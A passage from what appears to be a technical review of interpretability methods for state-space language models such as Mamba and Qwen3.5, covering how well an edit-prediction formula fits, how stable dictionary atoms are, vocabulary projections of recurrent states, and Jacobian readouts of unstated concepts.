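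In layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the formula fitted the measured changes with a median R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Young describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, G is fitted separately for each combination of prompt, atom and scored token. G also includes both the overlap with later keys and the effects of later layers. The R² is therefore much weaker evidence of predictive power than it appears.

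Other tests better show what the formula can predict. Young used it to choose a direction to write at a single position, aiming to raise a given token's score. The score moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between the predicted and measured changes was only 0.16.

Stronger edits, made at three positions and three times the usual size, caused tokens initially ranked between 100 and 1,000 to appear in all 300 continuations, up from a third. The success rate over all 1,200 trials was 25%, because these edits never worked for frequent, rare or semantically chosen tokens.

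The method also fails in other models, including a larger one. In Qwen3.5-4B, atoms beat deletion at only 48% of positions, no better than chance, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately than in the smaller model. A dictionary can therefore describe the state well without containing good replacements for individual writes. The formula's R² was −0.05 in Qwen3.5-4B and −0.07 in Mamba-2, worse than always predicting the average change.

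The decay factor is unlikely to be the main source of the formula's error on Mamba-2, although Young suggests that Mamba-2 needs a different one. Mamba-2 never erases along a key, and a change to its state shrinks by exactly the product of the decays. The error more likely comes from a step after the read, such as the gate, the normalization or a later layer, or from treating the write as diagonal.

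Unlike G and q_t, which depend on the text, a dictionary is meant to describe one head of the model across texts. But when Young repeated the training from different random starting points, fewer than 1% of the atoms had a close match in another run. The number of atoms of each broad type varied less, by 4% to 12%. An individual atom is still a useful pattern for an experiment, but there is little reason to think of it as a fixed component of the model.

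### Reading the state through the vocabulary

One can also examine the whole state without splitting it into writes. Its coordinates may look meaningless even when it holds a clear record, because the state affects the output only through the layer's reads. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* shows this for a one-layer Mamba without decay, gates or nonlinearities, trained to recall key-value pairs.

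The method treats every token in the vocabulary as a possible query, applies the token's read vector to the state and scores every possible answer. Suppose a text pairs Ann with Paris and Bob with Rome. Let the keys be (1, 0) for Ann and (0.6, 0.8) for Bob, and the values (1, 0) for Paris and (0, 1) for Rome. Adding the two writes gives a state with rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). The pairs are hard to see in this state but clearer in the table of answer scores.

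| Query | Score for Paris | Score for Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bob | 0.6 | 1 |

The correct answer has the highest score in each row, and the 0.6 entries come from the overlap between the two keys. In the trained model, the stored state looked random, but the table closely matched the pairs in the text. The projection uses only the model's own weights, so the pattern can't come from a separately trained decoder.

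The individual weights would not have shown this, because rotating the model's internal coordinates changes the weights but not the output. The study therefore also examined weight products that these rotations leave unchanged, and the products had the structure expected from the recall circuit described earlier.

The same projection applies to every text and produces a table that describes the state after that text. This method does not extend directly to deeper models, because a token's read vector there depends on what earlier layers computed from the context, so no single list of read vectors covers the whole vocabulary. Later layers also transform the result before it reaches the output.

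### Jacobian readouts

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, use a map that includes the later layers. For each layer, they calculate the Jacobian, which measures how a small change in the state would affect the model's final vectors at the current token and later ones. They average it over 1,000 texts to get one fixed matrix per layer. They then multiply a state by that matrix and apply the model's usual output step to rank the whole vocabulary. They do the same for the residual stream, the vector at each token to which every layer adds its output.

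The matrix describes the model's average behaviour, but it can be applied to a single state to describe one text at one token. Opposite effects can cancel in the average, as they can in the averaged matrices used for pruning, so the matrix may miss a direction that the model uses. For Mamba-3, Wang and Reid had to express each state in the current token's rotated coordinates before averaging, because the model stores its states in a basis that changes from token to token.

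The readouts were tested on tasks that require an unstated intermediate concept. The score is based on how high the right concept ranks in the best layer, and a perfect score is 1. These are the results for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters.

| Task | Residual stream | State | Both | Both, with state coordinates shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Multilingual | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
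| Order of operations | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Poetry | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Association | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Typo correction | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The state readout did better than the residual stream on all six tasks. The last column is a control with shuffled coordinates. Adding the shuffled state still improved on the residual stream alone in four tasks, so some of the gain doesn't depend on reading the state correctly, though most of it does, except in poetry.

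The model's state can keep a concept while the residual stream doesn't. One prompt asks what lies north of the U.S. state that contains the Space Needle, without mentioning Seattle. In layer 28 of Mamba-2, the state readout ranks "Seattle" first from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 in every layer at the words about the northern border, then returns at the last token. The opposite happens in a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, where "May" appears in the residual stream but never in the top 100 of the state readout.

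The number of words the readout recovers depends on the layers examined and the counting method, so it doesn't measure how much the state contains. When Wang and Reid examined 63 layers of Mamba-1 after lists of up to 80 words, about 7.5 earlier words ranked in the top five somewhere, but only 0.3 did when they examined a small subset of the layers. A different counting method, which breaks the projected state into a few vocabulary directions, gave a count of 18.7.

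They also edited states and residual streams to test whether the model uses these directions. In a concept-naming task, they pushed both the states and the streams away from the original concept and towards a new one, which put the new concept among Mamba-2's top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. Swapping the two concepts instead succeeded in 114, though the two edits also differed in size.

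Getting the model to reason with the new concept was much harder. If an edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the answer should become "Isaac", but the model often answers "Newton" instead. In Mamba-3, pushing only the state towards the new concept gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and pushing both the state and the residual stream gave it in none. In Mamba-2, where the state readout worked well, an earlier version of the state edit succeeded in only 1 of 90.
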